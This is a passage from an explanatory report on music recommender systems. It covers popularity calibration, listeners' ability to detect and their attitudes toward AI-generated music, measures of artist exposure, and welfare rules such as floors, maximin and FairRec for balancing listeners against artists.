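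None of this shows that the subscribers were less satisfied. A narrower list may be better for somebody who only wants true crime, and part of the drop in variety may come from podcasts with fewer category tags. The paper is written from the company's perspective and does not consider whether personalization made users better off. Its concern about variety is based on an earlier study of Spotify users, in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to start paying. If variety causes loyalty, a service that maximizes plays could lose subscribers later. The link might also exist because enthusiasts both explore more and stay longer.

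The experiment covered podcasts rather than music, and its effects shrank quickly once it ended. Two weeks of narrower suggestions apparently did not change people's habits, though years of them might. Still, a team measuring only streams would have recorded a 29% improvement and had no reason to investigate further.

### Matching a listener's taste for hits or obscure music

A service can check fairly quickly whether its recommendations are as popular as the music each listener chooses. Comparing average popularity works badly for people with mixed tastes. A listener who plays half chart hits and half unknown demos may have the same average as one who plays only moderately successful bands, but a playlist of moderately successful bands would suit only the second listener.

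Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, compare the whole range instead. Most of the team works at Amazon Music. They define an item's popularity as the number of times users have chosen it, and calculate a popularity calibration error (PCE) for each person as follows:

1. Take a share τ of the recommended items, starting with the least popular, and note the popularity level at which that share ends.
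2. Find the share of the person's own history at or below that level, and call it τ̂.
3. Repeat for m different values of τ and average the squared differences: PCE = (1/m) Σ (τ − τ̂)².

Suppose a quarter of a listener's recommended songs have up to 5,000 plays, half have up to 20,000 and three quarters have up to 100,000. In her own history, the shares at or below those levels are 55%, 80% and 95%. The differences are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, so the error is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 3, or about 0.07. A perfect match scores 0. At every level, the share is larger in her history than in her recommendations, so the service is recommending songs that are too popular for her. Squaring the differences hides their direction, so the researchers also plot the history shares (τ̂) against the recommendation shares (τ). Points above the diagonal mean the recommendations are too popular, and points below it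 mean they are too obscure.

The researchers tested a standard recommender on two sets of film ratings, one set of beer reviews and one of visits to places in Tokyo, each with between 2,293 and 138,493 users. None of the data concerned music. For films and beer, the recommendations were mostly less popular than users' own choices, which is the opposite of popularity bias. They also covered too narrow a range of popularity, so the most obscure suggestions were, if anything, too popular. For the Tokyo visits, the average popularity of the recommendations was close to that of users' own choices. Pushing everyone's recommendations towards less popular items by the same amount more than doubled the error on two of the four datasets.

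Music may well behave differently, but a service that wants to help obscure artists shouldn't assume that all its listeners want more obscure music. It also shouldn't treat a low error as proof of satisfaction. A listener's history partly reflects what the service recommended, so matching the history of someone who has heard mostly hits will bring her more hits.

The measure also distinguishes songs only by popularity. A folk singer's first recording and a track generated this morning may both have no plays, so a service could match a listener's taste for obscure music perfectly by filling her playlist with generated tracks. Whether that would satisfy her depends partly on whether she cares where music comes from.

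### Whether people can hear the difference

Blind listening tests measure only what people can hear. A listener who can't tell that a song is generated may still care whether it is, just as someone who can't taste the difference between free-range eggs and eggs from caged hens may still pay more for free-range.

In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played people pairs of songs without their titles. One song in each pair was made with the generator Suno and shared by its users on Reddit. The other was by an independent artist, from a collection researchers assembled in 2019, before commercial song generators appeared. Some pairs were random, and others contained two songs that sounded alike. The analysis covers 308 people who each judged four pairs and passed an attention check.

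When people named one of the two songs as the generated one, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than chance. For similar pairs they were right 66% of the time, and 75% when the songs had lyrics. These figures leave out the 43% of answers in which people said that both songs were generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. If those answers count as wrong, people were right 34% of the time.

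People who had played an instrument for more than ten years were more likely to be right, as were people who already knew about AI music tools. Listeners were also right more often when they commented on the vocals, the sound or technical details. So there were audible differences, at least for people who knew what to listen for and had a similar song to compare, which a playlist rarely provides. The generated songs dated from mid-2023 to February 2025, and generators have improved since, so these results may overstate how well listeners would do now.

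The best-known figure on this subject is that 97% of participants failed a test of identifying AI-generated music in a survey Ipsos ran for Deezer in October 2025, as Wendel reports for Deezer. The survey covered 9,000 adults in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. They heard three tracks and had to decide which, if any, were fully AI-generated. All three were rock samples, two of them generated and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). The Verge's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* points out that participants had to judge all three correctly to pass, so someone who got two right counted as a failure.

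A person who tossed a coin for each track would pass one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%) and fail 87.5% of the time. The participants failed more often than that, which suggests that they favored one answer. They may have expected music to be human. Someone who hears no difference but answers "human" four times out of five would pass with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, almost exactly the survey's result.

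The 97% is therefore consistent with people being unable to hear the difference, but doesn't prove that they can't. Even if people had some ability to spot generated music, the pass rate could be 3% if they were reluctant to call a track fake. With only three songs in one genre, a single very convincing fake could also make nearly everyone fail.

### Whether believing that AI made a song spoils it

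To test whether people care if AI made the music, researchers have to keep the music the same and change what listeners believe about it. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) did this with 76 instrumental excerpts in 15 styles, from trance to soul, all generated by 2024 versions of Suno and Stable Audio. The 178 participants each rated 18 excerpts on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. They told a third group to expect a mix of human and AI music and to guess which was which.

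Average liking was 2.88 in the AI group, 3.18 in the soundtrack group and 2.87 in the guessing group. After adjusting for differences between listeners, including their general attitude to AI, the gap between the first two groups shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. The plausible range for the adjusted gap ran from slightly below zero to 0.43, so the label might make no difference or a fairly noticeable one. The choice of generator had a larger effect, with Suno's tracks scoring 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's.

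The word "soundtrack" also suggests a film and a professional composer, which might have raised the scores even if the word "AI" did not lower them. A group told only that a human had composed the music would have made a cleaner comparison. It is also puzzling that people with a more positive view of AI liked the music more in every group, including the one that believed it came from films. The researchers suggest that these people may be more open to new technology in general, or that some participants recognised the sound of AI.

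In the guessing group, tracks that seemed more human also got much higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.78. But people may assume that music they already like was made by humans. The earlier experiments that Stammer and colleagues review had mixed results. Several found no bias against AI composers, and one found a bias in classical music but not in electronic music.

On this evidence, a label changes people's enjoyment of an excerpt by at most a few tenths of a point. But people care about more than enjoyment. When invited to comment, one participant wrote that AI music "undermines and abuses artists", while another did not mind where the music came from as long as it sounded good. The first participant could like a tune and still not want it in her playlist, which a rating from 1 to 5 cannot show.

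### What people say they want

Ipsos repeated the survey in 2026, with the same number of people in the same eight countries. It put the questions about recommendations, filters and curiosity only to people who use streaming services, more than 6,600 each year.

| Share who… | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| want clear labels on fully generated music | 80% | 80% |
| want to know when a service recommends it | 73% | 72% |
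| want to filter it out | 45% | 41% |
| would listen at least once out of curiosity | 66% | 61% |
| want it kept out of the main charts | 52% | 60% |

In 2026, the 80% who wanted labels wanted them on AI-assisted music as well. Far more people wanted labels than filters, so many apparently want to know when AI was used but don't want the music hidden. Opposition to generated tracks in the charts grew while interest in a filter fell. Some people may now be less concerned with what they hear themselves and more with who deserves recognition, but the survey did not ask for reasons.

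Opinions also depend on how much of the work AI does. Wendel reports that in 2026, 54% of people thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted the use of AI to produce, mix or master a track. Opinions vary by country too. In Brazil, 61% agreed that AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% overall. In the United States, the share who agreed fell by 17 points in a year to 37%.

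Deezer paid for both surveys and has an interest in the answers. It labels generated tracks, leaves them out of its recommendations and advertises both policies, and its chief executive welcomed the first survey as support for the company's efforts. The figures may still be accurate, and Ipsos used quotas to make its samples resemble each country's population. But in 2025, participants took the three-song test first. Most failed it, and 52% felt uncomfortable that they couldn't tell the difference, which may have made labels seem more urgent. The questions also didn't mention any drawback of a label or a filter, such as a higher price or the loss of a song people like.

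A Luminate survey points in a similar direction. According to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, net interest in the use of AI in music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025. A negative figure means that more people feel uncomfortable than comfortable. About a third of people were indifferent, a group that Deezer's headlines make easy to overlook.

People's answers about their own listening seem less reliable, since what they believed about their playlists differed from what Deezer found in new subscribers' playlists. Deezer (2026) put the share of new subscribers who arrived with at least one generated track at 43% in June, and by October 2026 it was nearly 57%. The increase may reflect the growing supply of generated music or a different mix of new subscribers.

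Both percentages are very sensitive to detection errors, because a single flagged track is enough to count. Deezer reports that its detector is 99.8% accurate, or wrong once in 500 tracks. If it wrongly flagged one human song in 500, a library of 420 human songs would have a 57% chance of containing at least one false alarm, and the finding would be meaningless. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the chance would be only 4%. The finding's reliability therefore depends on the detector's false-alarm rate, which is unstated and can't be worked out from the overall accuracy.

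### When plays and stated wishes conflict

A listener might say in a survey that she wants no generated music, yet finish generated tracks as often as other tracks. The service can follow her behaviour, follow her stated wishes or offer her a setting for generated music.

The argument for relying on listeners' behaviour rather than their survey answers is that they have to spend time on what they play, but don't have to act on what they tell a survey. People often describe themselves as more principled or adventurous than they are. In 2025, 40% of streaming users said they would skip fully generated music without listening to it, but the survey didn't check whether they do. Play data also covers every listener, including the majority who never answer a survey.

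However, plays show whether listeners care about a track's origin only when the track is labelled. Without a label, listeners don't know the origin, and the blind tests suggest they probably couldn't guess it. A service could show labels to a random half of its listeners and compare how often each half skips generated tracks. If listeners skipped 30% of these tracks without a label and 45% with one, the label would cause 15 more skips per 100 plays. A difference close to zero would be good evidence that most people don't care much in practice, whatever they say in Ipsos surveys.

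A listener's stated wish to avoid generated music can reflect concerns unrelated to sound, such as musicians' livelihoods or the treatment of people whose recordings trained the generator. A vegetarian who unknowingly enjoys a soup made with beef stock hasn't changed her mind about meat, and a restaurant that took her empty bowl as permission would be treating her badly. This seems a decisive reason to honor an explicit request to avoid generated music, but it doesn't justify applying the average wish to everyone. In 2026, 41% of streaming users wanted a filter, so a service that removed all generated music because of the survey would impose that choice on the other 59%.

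This split is the main argument for a setting that lets listeners filter out generated music. Deezer has promised one for the end of 2026, which Wendel describes as a way to exclude generated tracks from search. A setting lets people with different values use the same service. It also produces better data than a survey, because listeners who turn it on give up some music.

The weakness of a filter for generated music is that most people never change their settings, so they keep whatever the default is. If only one person in ten changes it, about 37% of all users would keep getting music they would rather avoid when the filter is off by default, and about 53% would lose music they never asked to lose when it is on by default. Asking every listener once, when they join or when the feature arrives, would avoid most of this problem. The service could then use plays of labelled tracks to learn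 what the people who left generated music on enjoy.

Personal settings can't satisfy every preference. The 60% who want generated tracks kept out of the main charts can't get that by changing their own settings, because everyone sees the same charts. The service or the chart company has to decide for everybody.

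## Measuring what artists receive

An artist whom the recommender passes over can't signal dissatisfaction the way a listener can by skipping a recommendation, so researchers judge how artists fare mostly by counting their exposure. Counting is easy, but deciding whom to count and what a play is worth to them is much harder.

### Shares, the Gini coefficient and ΔGAP

The simplest measure divides artists into groups by popularity and gives each group's share of all exposure. Suppose two stars get 400 plays each and eight other artists get 25 each. The top fifth of artists then has 80% of the 1,000 plays. But this share depends on where one draws the line between groups, and it would stay at 80% even if one of the eight took all the plays of the other seven.

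A Lorenz curve needs no dividing line. Rank the artists from least to most played. For each fraction of artists, counting from the bottom, the curve gives the fraction of plays they have between them. In the example, it passes through the point where 80% of artists have 20% of plays. If all artists had equal plays, the curve would be a straight diagonal, and it sags further below the diagonal as plays become more unequal. The Gini coefficient turns the sag into a single number:

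G = 1 − 2B, where B is the area under the curve when both axes run from 0 to 1.

Here B is 0.2, so G is 0.6. G is 0 when every artist has the same number of plays, and almost 1 when one artist in a large catalogue has every play.

Listeners left to themselves also play some artists far more than others, so a high Gini coefficient doesn't show that the recommender is at fault. To separate the two, Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mansoury (2020), in *Unfair Exposure of Artists in Music Recommendation*, compare recommendations with what people already play. They use the change in group average popularity, or ΔGAP:

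GAP(G) = total plays of the artists in group G / number of artists in G

ΔGAP(G) = (GAP in recommendations − GAP in listening data) / GAP in listening data

The number of artists is the same both times, so it cancels out. If both totals are on the same scale, ΔGAP is the relative change in the group's share. For example, stars with 30% of plays and 45% of recommendation slots have a ΔGAP of 0.5, and unknown artists whose share falls from 20% to 10% have a ΔGAP of −0.5.

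Abdollahpouri and colleagues call only this amplification unfair, so existing listening is their baseline for fairness. As with the popularity calibration error, a recommender could therefore get a perfect score of 0 by preserving a bias it created last year.

### Testing algorithms and streaming services

Abdollahpouri and colleagues tested several algorithms on the listening histories of 3,000 Last.fm users. They divided the artists into a mainstream group of 389, a middle group of 7,292 and a niche group of 345,124. The mainstream group, about 0.11% of the artists, drew more than 30% of all plays. Three standard algorithms gave mainstream artists more than their existing share and the other two groups less. Recommending the same hits to everyone had the same effect to an extreme degree, while recommending at random favoured niche artists at the expense of the other two groups.

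*Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) used the same listeners but calculated ΔGAP differently. It compared the average popularity of the artists recommended to each listener with that of the artists the listener already played. SLIM, the most accurate of three algorithms, scored 2.45, which means the artists it recommended were 3.45 times as popular as those listeners already played. A neural network called Multi-VAE scored 1.98, and WRMF, an older and less accurate method, scored 1.60. Recommending only the biggest hits scored 6.17 but was less accurate than all three, so more popularity bias does not always improve accuracy.

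The researchers then opened 12 accounts on each of Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. Each account followed the ten favourite artists of a real Last.fm listener and played one song by each. The next day, they recorded ten artists that the service recommended to each account. Measured with Spotify's popularity score, ΔGAP was 0.00 for Spotify, −0.13 for Amazon and 0.06 for YouTube. Measured with popularity on Last.fm, it was negative for all three.

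This is mildly reassuring about the services of the time, but 120 recommendations per service is a small sample, and the accounts were only a day old. The baseline was also each listener's favourite artists, who are probably better known than the others in her history, which would make the services look less biased than the algorithms.

Even a reliable score of 0 on this version of ΔGAP wouldn't show that artists are treated fairly. If a recommender always picked the same one of 100 equally popular folk singers, every listener would get an artist of the right popularity, but the other 99 singers would never be recommended.

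### How the bias reaches new tracks

Many recommenders predict a new track's audience from its description or audio, and are trained to imitate an established model. Meehan and Pauwels (2025) found in *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation* that such systems inherit the established model's popularity bias and make it worse. They score a new item highly if its description resembles a popular item's, whether or not anyone wants it. In a test with 12,601 new electronics products, 50 products filled 27.6% of the places in users' top-20 lists, about 70 times an equal share, while 1,326 products never appeared.

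The tests covered shopping and short videos, not music. If music recommenders behave the same way, tracks that sound like current hits start with an unearned advantage, and anyone with a music generator can make thousands of them.

Some of the same researchers turned to music in *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation* (Tamm, Meehan and colleagues, 2026). In one set of listening logs, 20 new tracks accounted for a fifth of listening to artists new to the listener. Every model they tested recommended these hits too little and tracks that hardly anyone played too much. Adding information about how people had responded to an artist's earlier songs could more than double accuracy, and the best model served less popular artists about as well as the other models did.

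The method draws on an artist's earlier songs, so the researchers excluded artists releasing their first track from the test. These artists accounted for 15% of the listening to new tracks in one dataset and 6.5% in the other. A service that adopted the method could report better average results for new tracks while debut artists gained nothing.

### When the bias grows

Popularity bias can also grow by driving people away. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, model a service with mainstream listeners, niche listeners and a recommender that keeps adjusting to whoever turns up. People who get what they like visit more often, and people who don't visit less. If the two groups look somewhat alike in the data, niche listeners start to drift away once the mainstream share of users passes a threshold, p*. With the notation simplified, it is:

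p* = v / (v + r)

Here v is how often niche listeners visit compared with mainstream ones, and r measures how similar the two groups look to the recommender. If r is 0.5 and both groups visit equally often, the threshold is two thirds, so a service with 60% mainstream listeners keeps both groups. If a rival service then draws niche listeners away so that they visit half as often, and r stays the same, the threshold falls to one half and the service no longer keeps both. The recommender learns less about niche listeners and serves them worse, so they visit even less and the threshold falls again. If the groups differ enough for r to be negative, the recommender can tell them apart and keeps both.

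Early growth does not rule this out. In one simulation with two groups of equal size, the threshold started at 0.53 and both groups visited increasingly often. Then the threshold fell to 0.49, and the niche listeners began to leave.

The researchers compared the model with about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. Close to half of the people who mostly played niche music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. When fitted to these data, the model predicted that niche listeners would leave. This is consistent with the theory, but people with unusual tastes may leave for other reasons, such as gaps in the catalogue. The researchers also measured the loss of listeners rather than artists' plays. Still, a niche artist will struggle to find an audience on a service that her likeliest fans have left,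 even if it ranks her songs fairly for everyone else.

### What a playlist placement adds

Editors choose songs they expect to succeed, so a song's success after they add it to a playlist doesn't show that the playlist caused it. In *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020) used methods that avoid this problem, drawing on Spotify's daily lists of the 200 most-streamed songs in each of 26 countries in 2017.

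When a song joined Today's Top Hits, a playlist with 18.5 million followers, its streams jumped, and when it left, they dropped by a similar amount. The average effect was about 260,000 streams a day, or 19.4 million over a typical stay of 75 days, which is almost a quarter of the total streams of an average song on the list.

The Global Top 50 playlist automatically lists the most-streamed songs, so comparing songs that just made it with songs that just missed shows the effect of being listed. Streams normally fall by a little under 2% from one rank to the next, but they fell by 6% between the 50th and 51st songs. Being on the list therefore added about 3 million streams per song.

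New Music Friday introduces 50 new songs each week, and its editors rank them differently in each country. Songs in first place were over 80 percentage points more likely to reach a country's top 200 than songs in 50th place. When Aguiar and Waldfogel compared the same song across countries, the gap shrank to just under 50 points, which suggests a substantial part of the gap came from editors spotting likely hits. First place on the American list added about 14 million streams. Songs stay on the list for only a week, but the effect was still visible 100 days later. It was similar for artists who had released nothing before 2017.

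The money is harder to estimate than the streams. At $3.97 per thousand streams, a place on Today's Top Hits was worth about $77,000 to rights holders. An earlier version of the paper, *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery*, valued almost the same number of streams at $116,000 to $163,000.

These figures may no longer hold. According to *The Sound of Salience* (Rackowitz and Haampland, 2025), a redesign of Spotify's app has since made the Top 50 playlists less prominent and given them more competition from personalised ones. The data also cover only songs popular enough to enter a top 200, so we can learn little from them about what a few hundred slots do for an unknown singer. The study also didn't measure which songs lost plays to the promoted ones, though some of the 19.4 million streams must have been diverted from other artists.

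Playlist choices can also shift exposure between groups of suppliers. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen report in *Platform Power Struggle* that independent labels' share of new-music promotion on Spotify rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020.

### Why exposure is not welfare

A thousand extra plays triple the total for a singer who had 500, and some may come from the first strangers who would go to see her perform. For a star with 50 million plays, they are an increase of 0.002%. A measure that adds up plays treats the two gains as equal. Both gains also earn about the same amount of money, roughly four dollars for rights holders at the rate Aguiar and Waldfogel used, and an artist may receive only part of that. Most of the value to the unknown singer therefore depends on what the new listeners do next.

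Plays often do nothing to build an artist's audience. In *Amplifying Artists' Voices* (Dinnissen and Bauer, 2023), a dance musician describes colleagues with huge Spotify play counts but no bookings or social media followers. He and two other musicians blame playlists that people shuffle in the background without looking up who is playing. Suppose one pianist gets 100,000 plays from a sleep playlist and 50 people go on to look for more of her music, while a songwriter gets 5,000 plays and 400 people look for more of hers. The songwriter has gained eight times as many potential fans from one-twentieth of the plays. A service could measure this interest by counting how many people choose another song by the artist within, say, a month.

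Exposure can make an artist worse off. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *What is fair?*, quote a Uruguayan musician who found that the automatic radio station based on his band also played artists whose ideology he rejects. His band works hard on its public image, and each play alongside those artists may damage it. He also complained that his profile listed songs from ten years earlier first because they had the most plays.

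### What artists call fair

Ferraro and colleagues interviewed nine musicians in Spanish between December 2019 and March 2020. Four came from Uruguay, four from Spain and one from Cuba. Two of the nine were women. Dinnissen and Bauer asked 17 artists in the Netherlands similar questions in early 2022.

Artists in both studies generally wanted services to recommend more music by less popular artists, and many wanted to know how the system chooses. The Dutch artists also wanted more control over which of their songs the service recommends and to whom, and in ten of the 14 interviews, artists suggested taking different types of listeners into account. But they did not ask for equal exposure, and they seem to want a fair chance of an audience more than a fixed number of plays. One said of the new music arriving every day that "a lot of it is simply... bad", and three pointed out that not everyone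 can be famous or even get recommended.

The two groups of artists differed in their views on gender. Ferraro and colleagues report that all nine of their musicians wanted services to promote women's music until listening is balanced, although their tally of remarks by topic includes none about gender from one of the nine. Of the Dutch artists, nine favoured promoting women and non-binary artists, six opposed any selection by gender, and two were undecided. Both groups had mixed opinions on local music. Three of the Spanish-speaking musicians supported quotas, and five others wanted services to promote local music but weren't sure quotas were the right method. Seven Dutch artists wanted more local recommendations, five preferred a global approach, and five were undecided.

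For generated music, the musicians' most important disagreement is about catalogue size. Three of the nine thought an artist with more songs should get more recommendations, four disagreed and two were unsure. One supporter argued that someone who makes 25 records is bound to be noticed in real life too. An opponent replied that he knew many amazing bands with a single album of ten songs. The supporter's argument is reasonable if 25 records represent years of work, but a generator can produce that much music in an afternoon.

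These studies included only 26 musicians, so they can show the range of opinion but not how common each view is. The interviews also took place before programs like Suno and Udio were widely available, and the questions didn't cover generated music. Musicians who now compete with it might answer the question about catalogue size differently.

### How unheard tracks distort the measures

Measures of exposure become misleading when a catalogue fills up with tracks that nobody plays. Suppose m unplayed tracks join n existing tracks that have a Gini coefficient of G. The new tracks add a flat stretch at the start of the Lorenz curve, and the old curve shrinks to fit the remaining n/(n + m) of the width. The area under it shrinks by the same factor, so:

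new Gini coefficient = 1 − (n/(n + m))(1 − G)

If four artists each have one track and all four tracks are played equally, the score is 0. Adding four unplayed tracks raises it to 0.5, even though no artist has lost any plays.

The same effect can hide progress. If a service lowers the Gini coefficient among its existing tracks from 0.95 to 0.94 while unheard uploads enlarge the catalogue by 30%, the overall coefficient rises to 0.954. Adding unheard artists also raises the share of plays that goes to the top 1%. The top 1% of 1,000 artists is ten people, but if 1,000 unheard profiles join, it becomes twenty people, whose combined share is bound to be larger.

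Unheard tracks don't affect ΔGAP, because they enlarge the group equally on both sides of the comparison. Generated tracks that the recommender plays do affect it. Suppose niche artists have 10% of plays and 8% of recommendations, for a ΔGAP of −0.2. If the service then moves 4% of all recommendations from famous artists to generated tracks that count as niche, the group's share rises to 12% and its ΔGAP to +0.2. The service appears to have corrected its bias against niche artists, but their own share of recommendations is still 8%.

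Profile splitting, in which one supplier presents itself as many artists, can make exposure look more equal than it is. If one artist has 900 plays and another has 100, the Gini coefficient is 0.4. If the first artist splits her music across nine profiles that get 100 plays each, all ten profiles have equal plays and the coefficient falls to 0, even though she still has 90% of the plays.

### Whom to count

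A service can avoid most of these distortions by counting the people behind the music instead of tracks or profiles. A bulk uploader with 10,000 tracks then adds only one person to the count. Counting people also follows from the earlier conclusion that a person's claim doesn't grow with the number of her uploads. It requires checking identities, which takes effort and may put off some amateurs. A band could count as one supplier or as several people, as long as the service is consistent.

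The measure should include artists based on a condition that doesn't depend on plays, such as a verified identity and a release in the past two years. Excluding everyone with fewer than, say, 1,000 plays would remove most of the flood of generated music, but also newcomers the service never recommended. The service could then improve its score by ignoring those newcomers completely.

To measure change over time, a service could follow a fixed group, such as everyone who met the condition on 1 January, and report later arrivals separately. It would also have to remove plays by bots and give separate figures for generated tracks.

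Even results for a well-chosen population need to be broken down by gender, country and career stage, because the Gini coefficient stays the same when two artists swap play counts. If every woman on a service swapped hers with a less popular man, the coefficient wouldn't change, but the results by gender would. Results by career stage would also have exposed the gap for debut artists in the work by Tamm and colleagues. Publishing these results doesn't commit a service to quotas, so artists who disagree about quotas could still support it.

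The figures need a benchmark, though, and the choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion. Suppose women make up 25% of a service's artists and get 20% of the plays that listeners choose for themselves and 22% of recommendations. That 22% is below their share of artists, above their share of listeners' own choices, and less than half of the 50% that one of the Dutch musicians wanted. A service should publish all three comparisons, since no single one is neutral.

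Measuring what artists receive also requires knowing who they are, and guessing is risky. A Dutch metal musician objected to inferring singers' gender from their voices, which in her genre often don't reveal it. Asking artists is more reliable, as long as the answer describes a real person. If AI personas were counted, one with a woman's name and face could raise women's measured share of exposure without any woman gaining a listener.

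## Choosing a rule to balance listeners and artists

In a simple example, a service has 100 slots to fill and three suppliers. Listeners finish 80% of the songs by A, an established artist, 70% of those by B, an emerging artist, and 75% of the tracks by G, who uploads generated music. If finished plays measure satisfaction, the service satisfies listeners most by giving A all 100 slots, which yields 80 finished plays. Moving a slot from A to B lowers that total by 0.1. A balancing rule determines how many slots to move.

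### The trade-off curve

A and B get 100 plays between them however the service divides the slots, so total plays can't measure what artists gain. Adding the square roots of each artist's plays can, because an extra play then counts for more when an artist has few. Going from 0 to 25 plays raises the square root by 5, while going from 75 to 100 raises it by only 1.3.

| Plays for A | Plays for B | Finished plays | √A + √B |
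|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 10.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 79 | 12.6 |
| 75 | 25 | 77.5 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 14.1 |
| 25 | 75 | 72.5 | 13.7 |

The first four rows lie on the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, which is the set of outcomes where neither listeners nor artists can gain without the other losing. The last row is off the curve because a 50/50 split is better for both sides. If only A and B are claimants, any outcome that gives G a slot is also off the curve, since giving that slot to A would please listeners more and earn A a play.

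The first ten slots given to B reduce finished plays by one and raise the artists' score by 2.6. The last 25 before equality reduce finished plays by 2.5 and raise the score by only 0.5. This is a good argument for moving some slots to emerging artists but stopping well short of equality. The curve doesn't determine exactly where to stop, so the service needs a rule.

### Bonuses, floors and maximin

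The simplest rule is a weighted sum that gives B a fixed bonus w for every play, where a and b are the plays of A and B:

score = 0.80a + (0.70 + w)b

If w is below 0.1, A gets every slot, and if it is above 0.1, B does. Listeners on a real service have different tastes, so the slots would switch at different values of w, but a small change in the bonus could still move a great many of them. One useful property of the rule is that a supplier who divides her plays among several profiles collects the same total bonus. However, the bonus is only for emerging artists, and A could open a new profile that looks like one.

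A floor gives every claimant a minimum number of plays and then maximises satisfaction with whatever slots are left:

maximise satisfaction, subject to xᵢ ≥ f for every claimant i, where xᵢ is the claimant's plays and f is the floor.

A floor of 25 gives A 75 slots and B 25. Its great advantage is that an artist can understand the promise and check whether the service kept it. But the floor stays the same no matter how much it reduces finished plays. If listeners finished only 10% of B's songs, she would still get 25 slots, and the floor would reduce finished plays by 17.5 instead of 2.5.

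Maximin gives the claimant with the fewest plays as many as possible, so A and B get 50 each. It follows Rawls in putting the worst-off first, and it would accept any loss to listeners or to A for one more play for B. In *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) show how large such losses can be. They simulated recommending 13,000 Twitter users to one another and gave increasing priority to the users who fared worst. Strong priority raised the combined score of the bottom tenth from 120 to 280 but cut the total for everyone from about 17,000 to 6,400.

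### Diminishing returns

Do and colleagues prefer a rule in which each extra play counts for less than the one before, without ever counting for nothing. Their welfare function is:

W = (1 − λ) Σ ψ(uᵢ) + λ Σ ψ(vⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the satisfaction of listener i, vⱼ is the exposure of artist j, and λ is the weight on artists. The function ψ can be a power such as the square root, a logarithm, or a negative power with a minus sign in front, and it can differ between listeners and artists. The further the exponent falls below 1, the more priority the rule gives to whoever has least, and it approaches maximin as the exponent goes to minus infinity.

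For the three suppliers, with g as G's plays, a simple version is:

score = 0.80a + 0.70b + 0.75g + 2.366 × (sum of the square roots of claimants' plays)

If A and B are the only claimants, the best division is 75 slots for A and 25 for B, which lowers satisfaction from 80 to 77.5. One more play adds about 1/(2√x) to √x, so another slot for A is worth 0.80 + 2.366/(2√75), and another for B is worth 0.70 + 2.366/(2√25). Both come to 0.937, so moving a slot either way would gain nothing. G's slots are worth 0.75 each, so G gets none.

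Unlike a floor, the rule gives an artist fewer slots when playing her songs would serve listeners less well. If listeners finished only 10% of B's songs, she would get about 2 slots instead of 25. But a claimant whose songs nobody ever finished would still get about 1.7 slots in every 100, because the first few plays count for so much. Taking the square root of finished plays instead of all plays would solve this.

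The weight of 2.366 was chosen to give a round answer here, and it suits only 100 slots. With 10,000 slots and the same weight, B would get about 112, or 1% instead of 25%, because the square roots grow more slowly than the number of finished plays. A service that kept the weight fixed as it grew would gradually stop helping emerging artists, without anyone deciding that it should. Calculating the square roots from shares of slots, and scaling satisfaction the same way, avoids this problem.

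Logarithms give similar results, also producing 75 and 25 with a weight of 3.75. However, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single claimant without plays would make the whole score minus infinity. To prevent this, Do and colleagues add a small constant to everyone's total.

A generalized Gini function sorts claimants from the fewest plays to the most and gives the lowest-ranked the largest weight:

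g(x) = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ

*Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) shows that with evenly spaced weights, maximizing this function is equivalent to reducing the Gini coefficient of exposure, because the total number of slots is fixed. With two artists, the one with less exposure has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of ½. Each slot that moves from A to B then adds ½ to the function until they have equal exposure. B gets no slots if the service multiplies the function by less than 0.2, and 50 if it multiplies by more. With thousands of artists, exposure changes in much smaller steps as the multiplier increases. The weights can also target a particular group, such as the worst-served tenth of listeners.

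These welfare functions have an advantage over subtracting a penalty for inequality, because a service can reduce that penalty by making better-off people worse off without helping anyone. Do and colleagues give an example, in which people are recommended to one another, where a heavy penalty drives everyone's utility to zero. To rule out such results, they require a ranking to be Lorenz-efficient. They add up the utility of the worst-off person, then the worst-off two, and so on, separately for listeners and artists, and require that no other ranking could raise one of these totals without lowering another. They prove that rankings that maximize their welfare functions always meet this condition. Giving artists exposure in proportion to how much listeners like them, which many researchers favour, sometimes fails to meet it. Do and Usunier prove that generalized Gini functions can produce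 every Lorenz-efficient ranking, while sums of powers or logarithms cannot.

### A guarantee for every artist

Biswas, Patro and colleagues (2022) turn the floor into a working algorithm, FairRec, in *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms*. It promises each artist a minimum number of exposures:

floor = ⌊αmk/n⌋

Here m is the number of listeners, k the slots each one has, and n the number of artists. The brackets mean rounding down, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the largest possible floor that the service wants to promise. With 1,000 listeners, 20 slots each and 1,000 artists, there are 20,000 slots, so the largest possible floor is 20. The algorithm then works as follows:

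1. Make as many copies of each artist as the floor promises.
2. Put the listeners in any order. In turn, give each one the artist she will probably like most among the remaining copies, but never the same artist twice.
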